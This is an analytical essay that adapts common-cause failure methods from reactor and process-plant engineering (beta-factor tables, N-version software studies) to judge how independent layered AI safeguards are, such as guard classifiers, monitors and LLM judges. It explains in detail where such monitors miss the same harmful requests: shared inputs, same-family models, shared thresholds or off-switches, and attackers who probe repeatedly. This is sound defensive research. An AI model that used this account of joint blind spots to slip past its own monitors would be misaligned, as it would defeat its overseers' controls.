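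The reply succeeds because Knight and Leveson's claim was narrow. They rejected independence for one problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and said they didn't know whether the result would extend to other programs. They never claimed that extra versions were useless. In their data, groups of three programs with a majority vote failed on about 0.004% of cases on average, compared with 0.07% for single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been about 0.0001%. So voting removed over 90% of failures, but the remaining failure rate was still nearly 40 times what independence predicts.

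Littlewood and colleagues warn that the average does not hold for every group of three programs. Some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so a developer who picked three programs at random could have ended up worse off than one who picked a single good program.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so that people working separately make mistakes in the same places. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had modeled this idea a year earlier in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*.

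They imagine all the programmers who might write a given program. For each case x, θ(x) is the share of these programmers whose programs would fail on it. This is what case difficulty means for software. Two programmers picked at random work separately, so on any one case their failures are unrelated, and the chance that both fail is θ(x) × θ(x). The overall rates are averages over all the cases that arrive:

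- single miss rate = average of θ
- joint miss rate = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between cases. It is never negative, so the joint miss rate is never lower than the square of the single miss rate. The two are equal only if every case is equally difficult.

Suppose two safeguard layers share no component, data or staff, and both check the same 1,000 harmful requests. Each layer misses 5% of the easy requests and 55% of the hard ones.

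| | Easy requests | Hard requests | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Missed by one layer | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Missed by both, on average | 2.25 | 30.25 | 32.5 |

Each layer misses 10% of all requests, so multiplying the two rates suggests that both will miss ten in every 1,000. In fact, both miss about 32. When the first layer misses a request, the chance that the request is a hard one rises from 10% to 55%. This raises the second layer's expected miss rate from 10% to 32.5%, even though the layer itself has not changed.

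This much overlap corresponds to a beta of 0.27 in the beta-factor formula, close to the 0.30 maximum in Humphreys' hardware table. An analyst who graded only what these two layers share would find no reason to mark them down and would give them a beta near the bottom of the scale.

The beta-factor formula is a special case of Eckhardt and Lee's. It assumes that a small share of cases, g, gets past every layer and that all other cases are equally difficult. Both models can therefore fit the same pair of layers, but their predictions for a third layer differ. With a beta of 0.27, a third layer lowers the joint miss rate from about 3.2% to 2.7%. In the example with easy and hard requests, a third layer lowers it to 1.7%, because each layer still catches 45% of the hard requests. Data on two layers can't show which prediction is right.

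Dependence between programs matters even when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee describe a population of programs in which no program fails on almost 99% of inputs and the average failure rate is two in 10,000. They calculate that a majority vote would need 17 programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if the programs failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues give a smaller example, in which a single program fails on 0.58% of demands and a pair fails together on 0.37%, whereas independence would predict 0.003%.

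With majority voting, adding programs also makes a wrong result more likely on any input that more than half of all programmers' programs would get wrong. The same applies to a voting panel of AI agents, but not to a stack of safeguards in which any one layer can stop a harmful case.

The model explains dependence better than it predicts it. Littlewood and colleagues point out that measuring θ for a single case would require many separately developed programs, which hardly any project has. The formula also gives an average over all the pairs that might have been written, such as programs 8 and 20 or programs 8 and 24.

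### How different methods can help

Eckhardt and Lee's programmers all draw on the same methods, so the same cases are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow the methods to differ. One team might have to use a different programming language or a different way of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty for each case, θ_A and θ_B, and the average over all cases becomes:

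joint miss rate = p_A × p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same cases are hard for both methods. It is negative if the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the probability that both fail is then lower than the product of their individual failure probabilities.

Suppose the second layer in the example above works so differently that none of its 100 hard requests are hard for the first layer. Each layer still misses 10% of the 1,000 requests, but on average both layers miss only 7.5 of the same requests, compared with ten for layers that fail independently and 32.5 for layers with the same hard requests. If the layers share half their hard requests, the average is 20.

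Judging by these numbers, beating independence shouldn't be the main aim. Going from 10 to 7.5 is a small gain, and even a perfect pair could gain only 10. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding the 32.5, and a second method can do that even if its difficulties are only partly different. But using different methods doesn't guarantee this, because a request may be hard due to something about the request itself, and then a different language or training method may not help.

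Forcing teams to work differently also has drawbacks. Airbus did it for the A320's flight-control software, but Boeing decided against software diversity for the 777 because doing so would have meant restricting communication between software engineers and system engineers. Boeing regarded that communication as an important defence against mistakes in the requirements, which would have affected every version.

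### A scoring table for software

Shorthill and colleagues wanted beta factors for the software in digital reactor controls but had almost no failure records. They adapted Humphreys' table, making three main changes.

They widened the range of beta to 0.001–0.999 because redundant controllers often run identical software, for which a ceiling of 0.30 would be too low. They replaced separation with input similarity, since putting two copies of a program in separate rooms makes no difference unless it changes their inputs. They also changed the weights to favour the sub-factors that affect diversity.

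| Sub-factor | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy and diversity | 23,976 | 4,265 | 759 | 135 | 24 |
| Input similarity | 23,976 | 4,265 | 759 | 135 | 24 |
| Understanding | 7,992 | 1,422 | 253 | 45 | 8 |
| Analysis | 7,992 | 1,422 | 253 | 45 | 8 |
| Man-machine interface | 11,988 | 2,132 | 379 | 67 | 12 |
| Safety culture | 6,993 | 1,244 | 221 | 39 | 7 |
| Control | 4,995 | 888 | 158 | 28 | 5 |
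| Tests | 11,988 | 2,132 | 379 | 67 | 12 |
| Total | 99,900 | 17,770 | 3,161 | 561 | 100 |
| Beta (total ÷ 100,000) | 0.999 | 0.178 | 0.032 | 0.006 | 0.001 |

Input similarity also has a half-grade, A+, at 10,112 points, and redundancy has both A+ at 10,112 and B+ at 1,799. Each full grade now divides beta by about 5.6, compared with 4.2 in the original.

Diversity and input similarity together account for 48% of the maximum score, compared with 27% for their counterparts in Humphreys' table. Shorthill and colleagues say that they also put more weight on defences involving human interaction. An A for man-machine interface does now add 0.12 to beta instead of 0.06, but that sub-factor's share of the total fell from 20% to 12%.

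To grade input similarity, the analyst divides the number of input sources by the number of components in the group. If every component reads the same source, the grade is A, however different the programs are. If each component has its own source, the grade is D or E, depending on how diverse the software is.

### The reactor case study

Shorthill and colleagues tried the table on a system that shuts down a reactor. The system has four divisions, each with its own sensors and two processors that use the readings to determine whether a shutdown is necessary. All eight processors run the same software.

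The eight processors form one group because they share their function, hardware, software and manufacturer. The two processors in each division also form a group because they share a location and therefore their sensor inputs. Each processor belongs to two groups and has a beta for each.

| Group | Hardware beta | Software beta |
|---|---|---|
| All eight processors | 0.045 | 0.429 |
| The two processors in one division | 0.123 | 0.568 |

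The two software betas add up to 0.997, so only 0.3% of a processor's software failures affect that processor alone, compared with 83% of its hardware failures. If the larger group had scored an A for input similarity instead of an A+, its beta would also have been 0.568, and the sum would have been 1.14, above the maximum possible value of 1.

The A+ looks doubtful because four input sources for eight processors give a ratio of 0.5, and the scoring guide appears to assign that ratio a B when the software has no diversity. That grade would lower the processors' beta from 0.429 to 0.371.

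The table has a more serious problem with the system's logic processors, which vote on the shutdown signals. They all run the same software and receive the same inputs, yet the table gives them a beta of 0.568. When identical programs in the same state receive the same input, if one fails, they all fail, so their beta should be close to 1. The table can't produce that value from diversity and input similarity alone, because the worst grades for both add only 0.48. Beta reaches 0.999 only if the system also gets poor grades for safety culture, analysis, tests and everything else.

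But a good safety culture doesn't make two copies of a program behave differently. It may help the team make fewer mistakes, which lowers the failure rate, p, but not the share of failures that the copies have in common. The additive formula also has the opposite fault. It would still give completely different programs with separate inputs a beta of 0.52 if the other six grades were all A.

The true value could also be below 0.568. The Tandem records suggest a beta of about 0.18 for copies whose internal states had drifted apart. So for identical software the table's value lies between the theoretical and field figures, and could be too high or too low.

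Shorthill and colleagues did not test their betas against failure data. They report that common-cause failures outweigh independent ones in their results, and that this matches their assumptions for a system with high redundancy and low diversity. That match is a check on whether the table behaves as designed, since they raised the ceiling and the weights on diversity with such systems in mind. They give no data to support the individual weights. The failure probability they multiplied by the betas, 1.9 per 10,000 demands, also came from a model, and they assumed it was the same for both kinds of processor. They hope to work with industry partners on cases with enough data.

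### Failure records from US reactors

The operating history of nuclear plants is the obvious place to look for such data. Idaho National Laboratory searched it on behalf of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and published the results in June 2026 as *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*. The laboratory used the event reports that plant operators send to the NRC and the nuclear industry's own reporting system, and sorted the digital failures into hardware and software.

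One of its recommendations is that the NRC should consider adding digital failures to the system in which it collects and codes failure data, and should update its reliability database to support further studies. This suggests that those databases don't yet cover digital equipment well enough for an analyst to look up a software beta, whereas SINTEF could calculate one for shutdown valves. Four years earlier, Shorthill and colleagues had said they relied on judgement because such data were lacking.

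Better databases would help only slowly with systems like the one in the case study. At 1.9 failures per 10,000 demands, one processor's software would fail about once in 5,300 demands. Littlewood and colleagues expect successive demands on a reactor's protection system to be months apart. At four demands a year, the first failure would take more than 1,300 years on average, and estimating beta requires several failures.

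## Scoring categories that carry over to AI safeguards

A guard classifier fails far more often than a reactor's protection software, so AI developers can collect failures much faster than nuclear engineers can. But AI developers still have to choose their layers before they can test them together, and a checklist could help them choose. Six of IEC's eight categories have a plausible counterpart for AI.

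| Category | Engineering question | Question for AI layers |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Are the channels on separate circuit boards, with separately routed cables? | Do the layers have separate inputs, contexts and hosting? |
| Diversity | Do the channels use different technologies, such as electronics and a relay? | Do the layers differ in model family, training data, written policy and vendor, and is any of them rule-based? |
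| Complexity and maturity | Have the design's techniques worked in the field for more than five years? | How long has each layer run in one fixed version? |
| Analysis and feedback | Do engineers analyse every field failure and use the results to change the design? | Has the developer run all the layers on the same cases and acted on the misses? |
| Procedures and human interface | Do maintainers finish and test one channel before they start on the next? | Can one person or one change alter the threshold, version or off-switch of several layers? |
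| Competence and culture | Have designers and maintainers learned how common-cause failures arise? | Who builds and reviews each layer, and do the same people work on several? |

The engineering questions paraphrase the longer list by Govardhan Rao and colleagues, so some appear under a different heading in the IEC standard. The AI questions are a proposal based on analogy. No standard contains them, and nobody has compared answers to them with counts of joint misses.

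*Common Cause Failure*, a page on a personal wiki about AI in nuclear plants, makes some of the same comparisons. It compares equipment diversity to using different models, and physical separation to using separate context windows (the text each model has in view when it answers). Its author considers different models a partial defence, because their training data overlap, and considers separate context windows a defence that developers can enforce.

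### Separation: inputs, context and hosting

Physical separation helps AI layers as little as it helps other software, so for AI safeguards this category instead covers whether the layers read the same input.

An assessor would need a diagram of which layer reads what, plus a sample of the exact text each layer received, because an earlier step may alter the text for several layers at once. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that takes digital fingerprints of files at public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read them only in part, and 74 of these had returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the point at which its software stops reading. Each of those 74 fingerprints was correct but covered only the start of the file. Similarly, if one gateway shortens long documents before a guard and a monitor read them, both will miss anything that was cut, even if one is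 a language model and the other a fixed rule.

Shorthill and colleagues made the same change for reactor software, but their input-similarity score would overstate how separate the inputs to AI safeguards are. A guard that reads the prompt, a second guard that reads the answer and a monitor that reads tool calls would count as having three separate sources and get a D or an E. But the model writes its answers and tool calls in response to the prompt, so a prompt that gets past the first guard affects everything the other two layers read. These inputs are only partly separate and should get a middle grade.

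Shared context can also link mistakes. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether a model's mistakes on different questions tend to occur together. Ali detected no pattern when drawing each answer independently, but found one when all the questions in one pass through the benchmark shared a random seed (which fixes the model's random choices) or a few-shot prompt (worked examples placed before the question). So if a guard and a monitor run on the same model, giving both the same examples could make them err together more often.

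Independent runs of one model can still miss the same cases. If a model gets a question wrong nine times in ten, each run will probably get it wrong, even in a separate context. Ali's result supports giving some credit for separate contexts, but it comes from one model's answers to benchmark questions, so it isn't enough to set the amount.

Hosting is the one part of this category that keeps its original meaning. If two classifiers run on the same servers, and the system lets traffic through whenever a classifier doesn't answer, an outage makes both layers miss every case until someone notices.

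Shared hosting shouldn't lower a checklist score. Hauge and colleagues describe several shutdown valves that closed too slowly during a fire. All of them drew power from one hydraulic unit, and a recent overhaul had probably left air in its lines. The SINTEF team concluded that such a unit should ideally have its own entry in the reliability calculation, as a separate source of failure. Shared servers likewise belong in the diagram of the stack, and taking off points for them as well would count the same outage twice.

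### Diversity: vendors and model families

In the engineering version, two channels earn points if one is electronic and the other a relay, or if one sensor measures pressure and the other temperature. This criterion carries over well to AI, but some differences between AI layers matter less than they seem to.

Vendor and model family are the easiest differences to inspect. An assessor needs the name and version of each layer's model and the base model that its vendor started from. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one from Hugging Face and Stanford's HELM. For the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer. They then estimated how this agreement changes with the features that the two models share.

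| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement | 42.3% | 60% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | Not recorded |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

When two models of average accuracy on the Hugging Face leaderboard both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time if they have different companies and architectures, and about 54% of the time if they share both. Changing both therefore removes about a third of the agreement beyond chance. On HELM, changing the company removes only about 8% of it. In a third test, in which 20 models rated 1,800 pairings of résumés and job descriptions, sharing a company had no clear effect.

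One grade in Humphreys' table removes about three quarters of a sub-factor's points. These results don't justify a full grade for using a different vendor.

The figures don't translate directly into beta. A multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, while a guard that passes a harmful request can be wrong in only one way. Agreement on wrong answers suggests a common source of mistakes, but it doesn't give the chance that two guards miss the same request. For a checklist, the study is more useful for ranking coupling factors than for setting their weights.

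On HELM, accuracy had a much larger effect on agreement between models than the company that made them. This gives some support to Littlewood's worry that beta may rise as components improve, possibly because the questions good models still get wrong are those with a very tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. If so, the agreement comes from case difficulty, and changing vendors would not remove it.

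Ali's comparison of 24 models supports the same conclusion. Beyond overall skill, the largest pattern in their errors was a preference for certain answer letters, which stayed with the letters when Ali rotated the options. That pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in every rotation, a marginal excess remained, which Ali traced to that model and two pairs of near-duplicates. This suggests that vendor and family questions are mainly useful for spotting layers that are almost the same model under different names.

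Such pairs can be hard to spot. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the benchmark. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two models. An assessor who checked only the vendors' names would have given this pair full credit for diversity.

Panels of AI judges provide another measure. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 2026 study by Kohli, in which nine language-model judges from seven families carried about as much information as two independent judges. The number of independent votes among n judges with an average correlation of ρ is:

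independent votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If nine judges are equivalent to two independent votes, ρ is about 0.44. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that the judges were scoring generated text rather than auditing a system, and that they did not re-examine how Kohli arrived at the figure. They also give no comparable number for nine judges from one family, so the result shows that a lot of correlation remained among judges from seven families, but not how much using different families reduced it.

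### Diversity: training data, policy and rules

Overlapping training data is a common explanation for these shared errors, but it is difficult to test. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compared how four model families from different companies described writing systems, and found that all four erred in the same direction on the same features. The paper attributes this to the web text that all four trained on, and states that the models differ in essentially every other respect.

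Attributing shared errors to overlapping data alone seems premature. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, also lists similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes. Comparing models that share all three can't separate their effects.

The forecasting study found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors on 568 yes-or-no questions. These figures overstate what the models have in common, because part of the correlation comes from subtracting the same outcome from every model's forecast to get its error. Two forecasters who put 50% on every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had learned from entirely different sources.

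An assessor usually can't inspect a large model's training data, and *Common Cause Failure* identifies no established method for analysing how much shared training data contributes to joint failures. The examples used to train a guard classifier are easier to examine. If two guards learned from the same labelled examples, or if one language model labelled the examples for both, they may have learned the same mistakes. A sensible rule is to give credit only for data the assessor can examine, not for a vendor's assurance that its data are different.

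Developers sometimes try to make layers diverse by giving one model several sets of instructions. According to Kim and colleagues, a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues found little variety in the code that a single model wrote, and changing the prompt or the randomness settings didn't increase it. Separate prompts may therefore earn some credit for separation, as Ali's result suggests, but they shouldn't earn any for diversity.

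The written policy, which defines what counts as harmful, is a coupling factor that a list of components doesn't reveal. If two guards from different vendors follow a policy that omits some kind of harm, both will let it through, even though both work as their developers intended. Ghanem and Al-Bander recognise a similar problem, where the person who writes a checking program and the person who configures the AI agent work from the same mistaken specification. To find such gaps, an assessor would compare the policy with past incidents.

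A drawback of using a second policy is that the two layers may disagree about what should count as a miss. One compromise is to have separate authors write the policies and a third person compare them, which is closer to Boeing's approach to requirements than to Airbus's.

Pairing a language model with a rule-based layer is the closest counterpart to pairing electronics with a relay. A fixed rule that blocks payments above a limit has no training data and no model family, so it cannot share a language model's blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore judge such a check only by the data path it shares with the system it checks, and they note that it covers only what its author wrote it to cover.

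The difference between a rule and a monitor most deserves a high diversity score, although the argument for this rests on how rules work rather than on a measured joint miss rate. A high score also doesn't mean that the rule catches much. Suppose a payment rule catches 5% of all harmful actions, and the monitor is equally likely to catch those actions and any others. The two layers' misses are then unrelated, so the rule gets an excellent diversity score, but adding it lowers the joint miss rate by only a twentieth. Assessors should therefore report the diversity score next to the layer's own miss rate.

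### Time in service

Engineers give credit for a design whose techniques have worked in the field for more than five years, and for a simple system, such as one with no more than ten inputs or outputs per channel. For an AI layer, the comparable measure of field experience is how long one fixed version has been in service. The version includes the model's weights, its instructions, its threshold and any rules it applies. If a developer retrains a guard every three months, no version has more than three months of service.

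An assessor would read the version history and compare it with a record of what was running. Ghanem and Al-Bander show why the comparison matters with the example of a guardrail package that shipped with most of its rules unloaded and gave no warning. An assessor would have learned very little about that package's protection from its name and version number.

Service time is also weaker evidence of reliability for an AI layer than for a valve. On the installations that SINTEF studied, staff typically tested the equipment once a year and recorded the result, so a valve with ten good years had passed about ten tests. When a guard passes a harmful request, nothing breaks and the operator may never find out. A year without recorded misses could mean that the guard is good or that nobody looked. Credit should therefore depend on how many past cases were checked, rather than on months in service.

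The question about simplicity carries over only to rule-based layers. An assessor can go through every branch of a payment rule, but a language model accepts any text, so counting its inputs is meaningless.

Kim and colleagues didn't include service time in their regressions, and their finding about accuracy suggests that replacing an old model with a better one may increase shared mistakes. No evidence links service time to joint misses, so this category should carry little weight.

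### Testing the layers on the same cases

The engineering questions cover whether designers looked for shared causes in their failure analyses, and whether they study every field failure and change the design in response. These questions keep their meaning for AI safeguards. AI developers are better placed to do this work because, unlike engineers working with valves, they can run every layer on the same thousands of cases and count the joint misses.

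A developer who has run this test has measured phi and the conditional miss rate for those cases, and no longer needs a checklist to estimate them. The work that follows the test reduces dependence, so this category should award points for changes that the developer made because of a miss and then tested on new cases, rather than for the test itself.

A response to a miss doesn't always remove its cause. Hauge and colleagues saw maintenance staff replace failed detectors with the same type without further analysis, and lubricate stuck valves, which then worked for a while. A developer who adds a missed request to one guard's blocklist does much the same thing. The request won't get through again, but whatever made two layers miss it is still there.

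For every failure caused by a mistake in design, installation or maintenance, SINTEF's reviewers also asked whether the same mistake could have affected other components. If so, they recorded it as a potential common-cause failure. They used these records to find weaknesses, and did not count them the same way as real joint failures when estimating beta. AI developers could keep a similar list. When the monitor catches something the guard missed, they could ask whether a slightly different case would have got past both.

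Training both the guard and the monitor on the same missed requests should reduce joint misses on similar requests, but it carries a risk because it also gives the two layers more training data in common. An additive checklist would raise one score and lower the other, but only a test on cases that neither layer trained on can show which effect is larger.

An assessor also has to examine how the developer decided what counted as a miss. IEC's method assumes that the self-tests are as trustworthy as the equipment's safety level requires, but IEC notes that developers don't always hold them to the same standard as the main control software. Developers of AI safeguards often use a language model to judge whether an answer was harmful. Kim and colleagues simulated this by having one model mark other models' answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because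 it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was sometimes especially large for models from the judge's own company.

If the judge is from the same model family as the guards, the misses they all share are the most likely to go uncounted. The assessor should ask for a human-labelled sample, and for the number of harmless requests each layer blocked, since a layer can avoid misses by blocking everything.

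### Thresholds, updates and off-switches

The written procedures that engineers ask about include staggered maintenance, in which a technician finishes work on one channel and lets its self-tests run satisfactorily before anyone starts on the next. This protects against repeating the same mistake on every channel, as could happen in SINTEF's example of a single operator who calibrates all the level sensors on a tank.

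In the AI version, an assessor checks whether one person or one change can alter several layers at once. The assessor would look at who has permission to change each layer, the dates in the change log, and whether two layers read their thresholds from the same settings file. If a team raises the blocking threshold for two classifiers on the same afternoon to reduce complaints about false alarms, both immediately let more harmful requests through. If it changes one classifier and reruns the test cases before changing the other, it may notice the problem while one layer still works as before.

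An off-switch that controls several layers belongs in the stack diagram, as shared hosting does. Suppose three layers together miss 0.1% of harmful cases, and those cases arrive evenly through the year. If someone turns all three layers off for one day of maintenance a year, that day adds about 0.27 percentage points, raising the joint miss rate to about 0.37%, nearly four times the original. Better classifiers would not catch any of the cases missed that day.

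The research on shared errors does not apply to this category because it compares models, not the people who configure them. The case for credit is still stronger here than for vendors, because the mechanism is certain and the assessor can check permissions and logs. Separate permissions and staggered updates should receive substantial points. A shared switch should have its own probability in the calculation, based on how often and for how long operators use it.

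### Who builds and reviews each layer

The engineering questions in this category cover training, such as whether designers and maintainers have learned what causes common-cause failures. A developer can teach the same thing to the people who build AI layers, and an assessor can check the training records. But training alone doesn't make two layers different, because a team that understands common causes may still buy both of its guards from one supplier.

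For AI layers, it is more informative to ask whether the same people write the policy, choose the training examples, set the threshold and review the result for more than one layer. An assessor would ask which people or teams did each task. This makes the category more like IEC's diversity questions, which cover whether different designers worked on the channels without communicating.

Separate teams deserve only modest credit, because Knight and Leveson's programmers made many of the same mistakes despite working separately. If two teams use the same language model to generate or label their training examples, they lose much of the benefit of being separate.

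A separate reviewer may help more than a separate builder, but only if the reviewer uses different tools. The British government's risk-management toolkit for AI in the public sector recommends testing by separate teams to counter groupthink. Ghanem and Al-Bander, discussing the toolkit, point out that testers who rely on a model from the same family as the system under test inherit the blind spots they are supposed to find.

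### The Ghanem and Al-Bander rubric

Ghanem and Al-Bander's September 2026 paper has the closest published equivalent to such a checklist, a rubric for grading how independent an auditor is from the AI system it audits. The grade depends on how much of their substrate the two systems share. A system's substrate is the paper's term for the components it depends on, which are its foundation model, the data used to fine-tune and align that model, the tools it connects to, its guardrails and its hosting.

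| Grade | What the auditor and the audited system share |
|---|---|
| 0 | Model family and version, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting |
| 1 | Tools, guardrails or hosting, but with a different model version |
| 2 | At most a cloud provider; the model family, vendor and tools are different |
| 3 | No learned component; the data paths are separate, and outsiders can verify where each component came from |

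Two more scales, also from 0 to 3, cover who controls the auditor and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. On the auditor scale, an agent or team that reviews its own work gets 0, a second team in the same reporting line gets 1, an outside firm paid by the audited organisation gets 2, and an auditor appointed and paid by a third party gets 3. The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores.

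Ghanem and Al-Bander designed the rubric for audits, so applying it to two layers of one stack extends it beyond its original purpose. The rubric covers the six categories unevenly.

| Category | Coverage in the rubric |
|---|---|
| Separation | Tools, hosting and data path have grades, and shared prompts count at grade 0 |
| Diversity | Family, vendor and rule-based checks have grades, but training data appears only in the definition of substrate and written policy has no grade |
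| Complexity and maturity | Assessors must record the configuration actually running, but not how long it has run |
| Analysis and feedback | The audit procedure includes tests, but they don't affect the grade for shared components |
| Procedures and human interface | Assessors record who hosts each system and can instruct it, but not whether one change affects both |
| Competence and culture | The scale for control covers independence, not training |

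The scale for who controls the auditor is the least relevant to joint misses. In their calculations, Ghanem and Al-Bander treat it as the chance that an auditor reports a fault it has found. A guard from an independent organisation misses the same requests as an identical guard from the developer's own team.

The rubric's rule for missing information is its most useful part for a checklist. If either side withholds the origins of its components, the grade for shared components cannot exceed 1. If the Google and Writer models had used separate tools, their different vendors would have earned them a 2, but the cap would have held them at 1 unless both companies had disclosed how they built them. Ghanem and Al-Bander expect vendors to object to the cap. They also concede that it depends on disclosures being true and complete, which an assessor may not be able to verify.

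A developer who buys a guard from a company that won't name the base model will normally get the capped grade. An additive checklist would need a similar rule, because otherwise the layer would lose only a few points for an undisclosed base model and could make them up with good marks for training and procedures.

Some common arrangements fit the grades badly. In their review of earlier work, Ghanem and Al-Bander place trusted monitors at grade 2 or above. But if the developer uses its own older, weaker model as the monitor, both models come from the same vendor, so the grade can only be 1 according to the table. Two guards from different vendors that share a tool connector fall between the descriptions of grades 1 and 2.

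The boundary between 2 and 3 is also unclear. In the table, either models from several vendors or a rule-based check is enough for a 3, if the data path is separate and the origins are verifiable. In the text, Ghanem and Al-Bander pair the two, asking for a rule-based check because differences between vendors don't bring the correlation close to zero. The text is the safer guide, since the nine judges from seven families amounted to only about two independent votes.

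## Where the checklists and AI safeguards do not match

IEC's other two categories, environmental control and environmental testing, guard against heat, damp, vibration and electrical interference, which can disturb every channel at once. None of these conditions changes what a classifier decides about a request, so an AI checklist has to drop or replace both categories.

Environmental testing and environmental control make up a large part of the score. In the 2000 edition, IEC gives 20 points, more than for any other question, to a system that has passed tests for all relevant environmental influences at the level set by recognised standards. Environmental control is worth up to 10 more. IEC's worked example of an ordinary redundant logic system scores 44.5 points, a third of them from these two categories.

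Simply deleting the environmental points would distort the result. IEC assigns a logic system a beta of 5% if it scores below 45 points, 2% from 45 to 70, 1% from 70 to 120 and 0.5% above that. Its example of a diverse system, which pairs an electronic channel with a relay, scores 59 and has a beta of 2%. Without the environmental points, it would score 44 and have a beta of 5%, the same as the system with no real diversity.

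Counting inapplicable questions as met creates the opposite error. In their 70-question version, Govardhan Rao and colleagues give "not applicable" the same credit as "yes". Their example set of pressure sensors gets the top rating for separation with 11 yes answers and four that don't apply. Suppose an AI stack has middling ratings in eight of their ten groups of defences, and the organisation's safety culture sets a ceiling of 20% on beta. Leaving out the two environmental groups gives a beta of 10%. Marking them "not applicable" lowers it to 8.4%, even though protection from heat does not make two classifiers miss different requests.

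IEC's maximum beta doesn't transfer either. A logic system that scores no points gets a beta of only 5%, because IEC set its maximum lower than usual to reflect the other parts of the standard, which reduce design mistakes. A developer who hasn't followed those parts can't justify using the lower maximum. Two copies of the same guard would miss nearly the same requests, even if the table gave them a beta of 5%.

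### New kinds of input as a replacement for heat

One environmental question is whether the system will always operate within the temperature, humidity and vibration ranges engineers tested it in, without outside help such as air conditioning. The obvious AI version is whether the layers receive only the kinds of input developers tested them on, such as the same languages, file types, lengths and subjects. An assessor could check this by comparing a sample of live traffic with the test set.

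The comparison works in one important respect, because a new kind of input reaches every layer at once, as heat does. The two layers from the earlier example share nothing, and each misses 5% of easy requests and 55% of hard ones. When 100 of every 1,000 requests are hard, each layer misses 100 requests, and about 32 get past both. If the service opens in a new market and hard requests rise to 300 in every 1,000, each layer misses 200, and about 92 get past both. The conditional miss rate rises from 32.5% to 46%, although nobody has changed either layer.

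A circuit board that works at −10 °C and at 50 °C will almost certainly work at 20 °C, because 20 °C lies between them. Kinds of text have no such order, so a guard that works on English and on Portuguese may still fail on a message that mixes them. No assessor can list every relevant kind of text in the way a standard can specify how hard to shake a circuit board.

Heat is also separate from the equipment's job. For example, a pressure sensor's job is to measure pressure, and heat interferes with the measurement. A classifier's job is to classify its inputs, so a shift in input changes the cases themselves. The shift is therefore part of case difficulty, and developers have to measure its effect on new cases.

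The range question is a fair replacement. A service that rejects file types and languages its developers never tested deserves some credit, since this is its closest equivalent to air conditioning. The 20-point testing question only resembles a fair replacement, because no developer can honestly claim to have tested all relevant inputs. Another environmental question, about locked cabinets, becomes a question about who may change each layer's settings, but the checklist already covers that under procedures.

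### Tests that find a failure in time

The credit for diagnostic tests, Z, can be large. In IEC's example, good tests lower the beta for failures they detect from 5% to 1% in the ordinary redundant system and from 2% to 0.5% in the diverse one.

To earn any credit under IEC, a logic system's tests must find at least 60% of failures and run at least every five minutes. Full credit requires 99% and intervals under a minute. Broadly, when a test finds a fault, the system must also shut down automatically, keep its ability to shut down safely if more faults follow, or have staff who investigate and repair the channel within the test interval. IEC notes that process plants usually can't shut down that fast, and those that keep running get no credit for tests of their logic systems.

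An AI layer can meet these conditions for failures in which it stops working altogether. If a developer sends a known harmful request through each layer every minute and halts traffic when one gets past, the test will catch a crashed classifier, a wrong threshold or a set of rules that never loaded, so it deserves some credit.

It is not fair to apply the checklist's treatment of diagnostic tests to ordinary misses, where a working layer reads a harmful request and lets it through. IEC describes diagnostic tests as comparing the system's operation with predefined states. A live request has no predefined right answer, and a developer who had a way to determine one would use it as the classifier.

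Staff eventually discover even a hidden valve failure, either in a test or when they need the valve. When an AI guard misses a harmful request, it has failed at the moment it was needed, but the only visible result is an ordinary-looking answer.

When a monitor blocks something the guard missed, it reveals the guard's mistake, but giving Z credit for this would count the monitor twice. The joint miss rate already accounts for everything the monitor catches.

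Repeated attempts may be an exception. If the monitor stops a request and the developer suspends the account or fixes the guard before a variant gets past both layers, the delay helps in the same way as the slow overheating in IEC's cooling-fan example. The developer would have to act faster than new variants arrive, so a weekly review of the logs earns no credit against someone who can try a hundred variants in an afternoon.

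Staggered maintenance, for which IEC gives two points for logic and three for sensors and actuators, depends on the same assumption. For AI layers, it helps only if the test set that the developer reruns between updates contains cases affected by the change. Otherwise, a harmful change can reach both layers undetected, even if the updates are a week apart.

### Attackers, test recognition and one definition of harm

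None of the 70 questions that Govardhan Rao and colleagues collected concerns a person trying to defeat the channels. The closest ones cover restricted access and outside causes such as fire, vehicle impact and lightning. Lightning may hit two channels at once, but people who attack AI systems deliberately search for weaknesses that the channels share, and they can often learn from each refusal.

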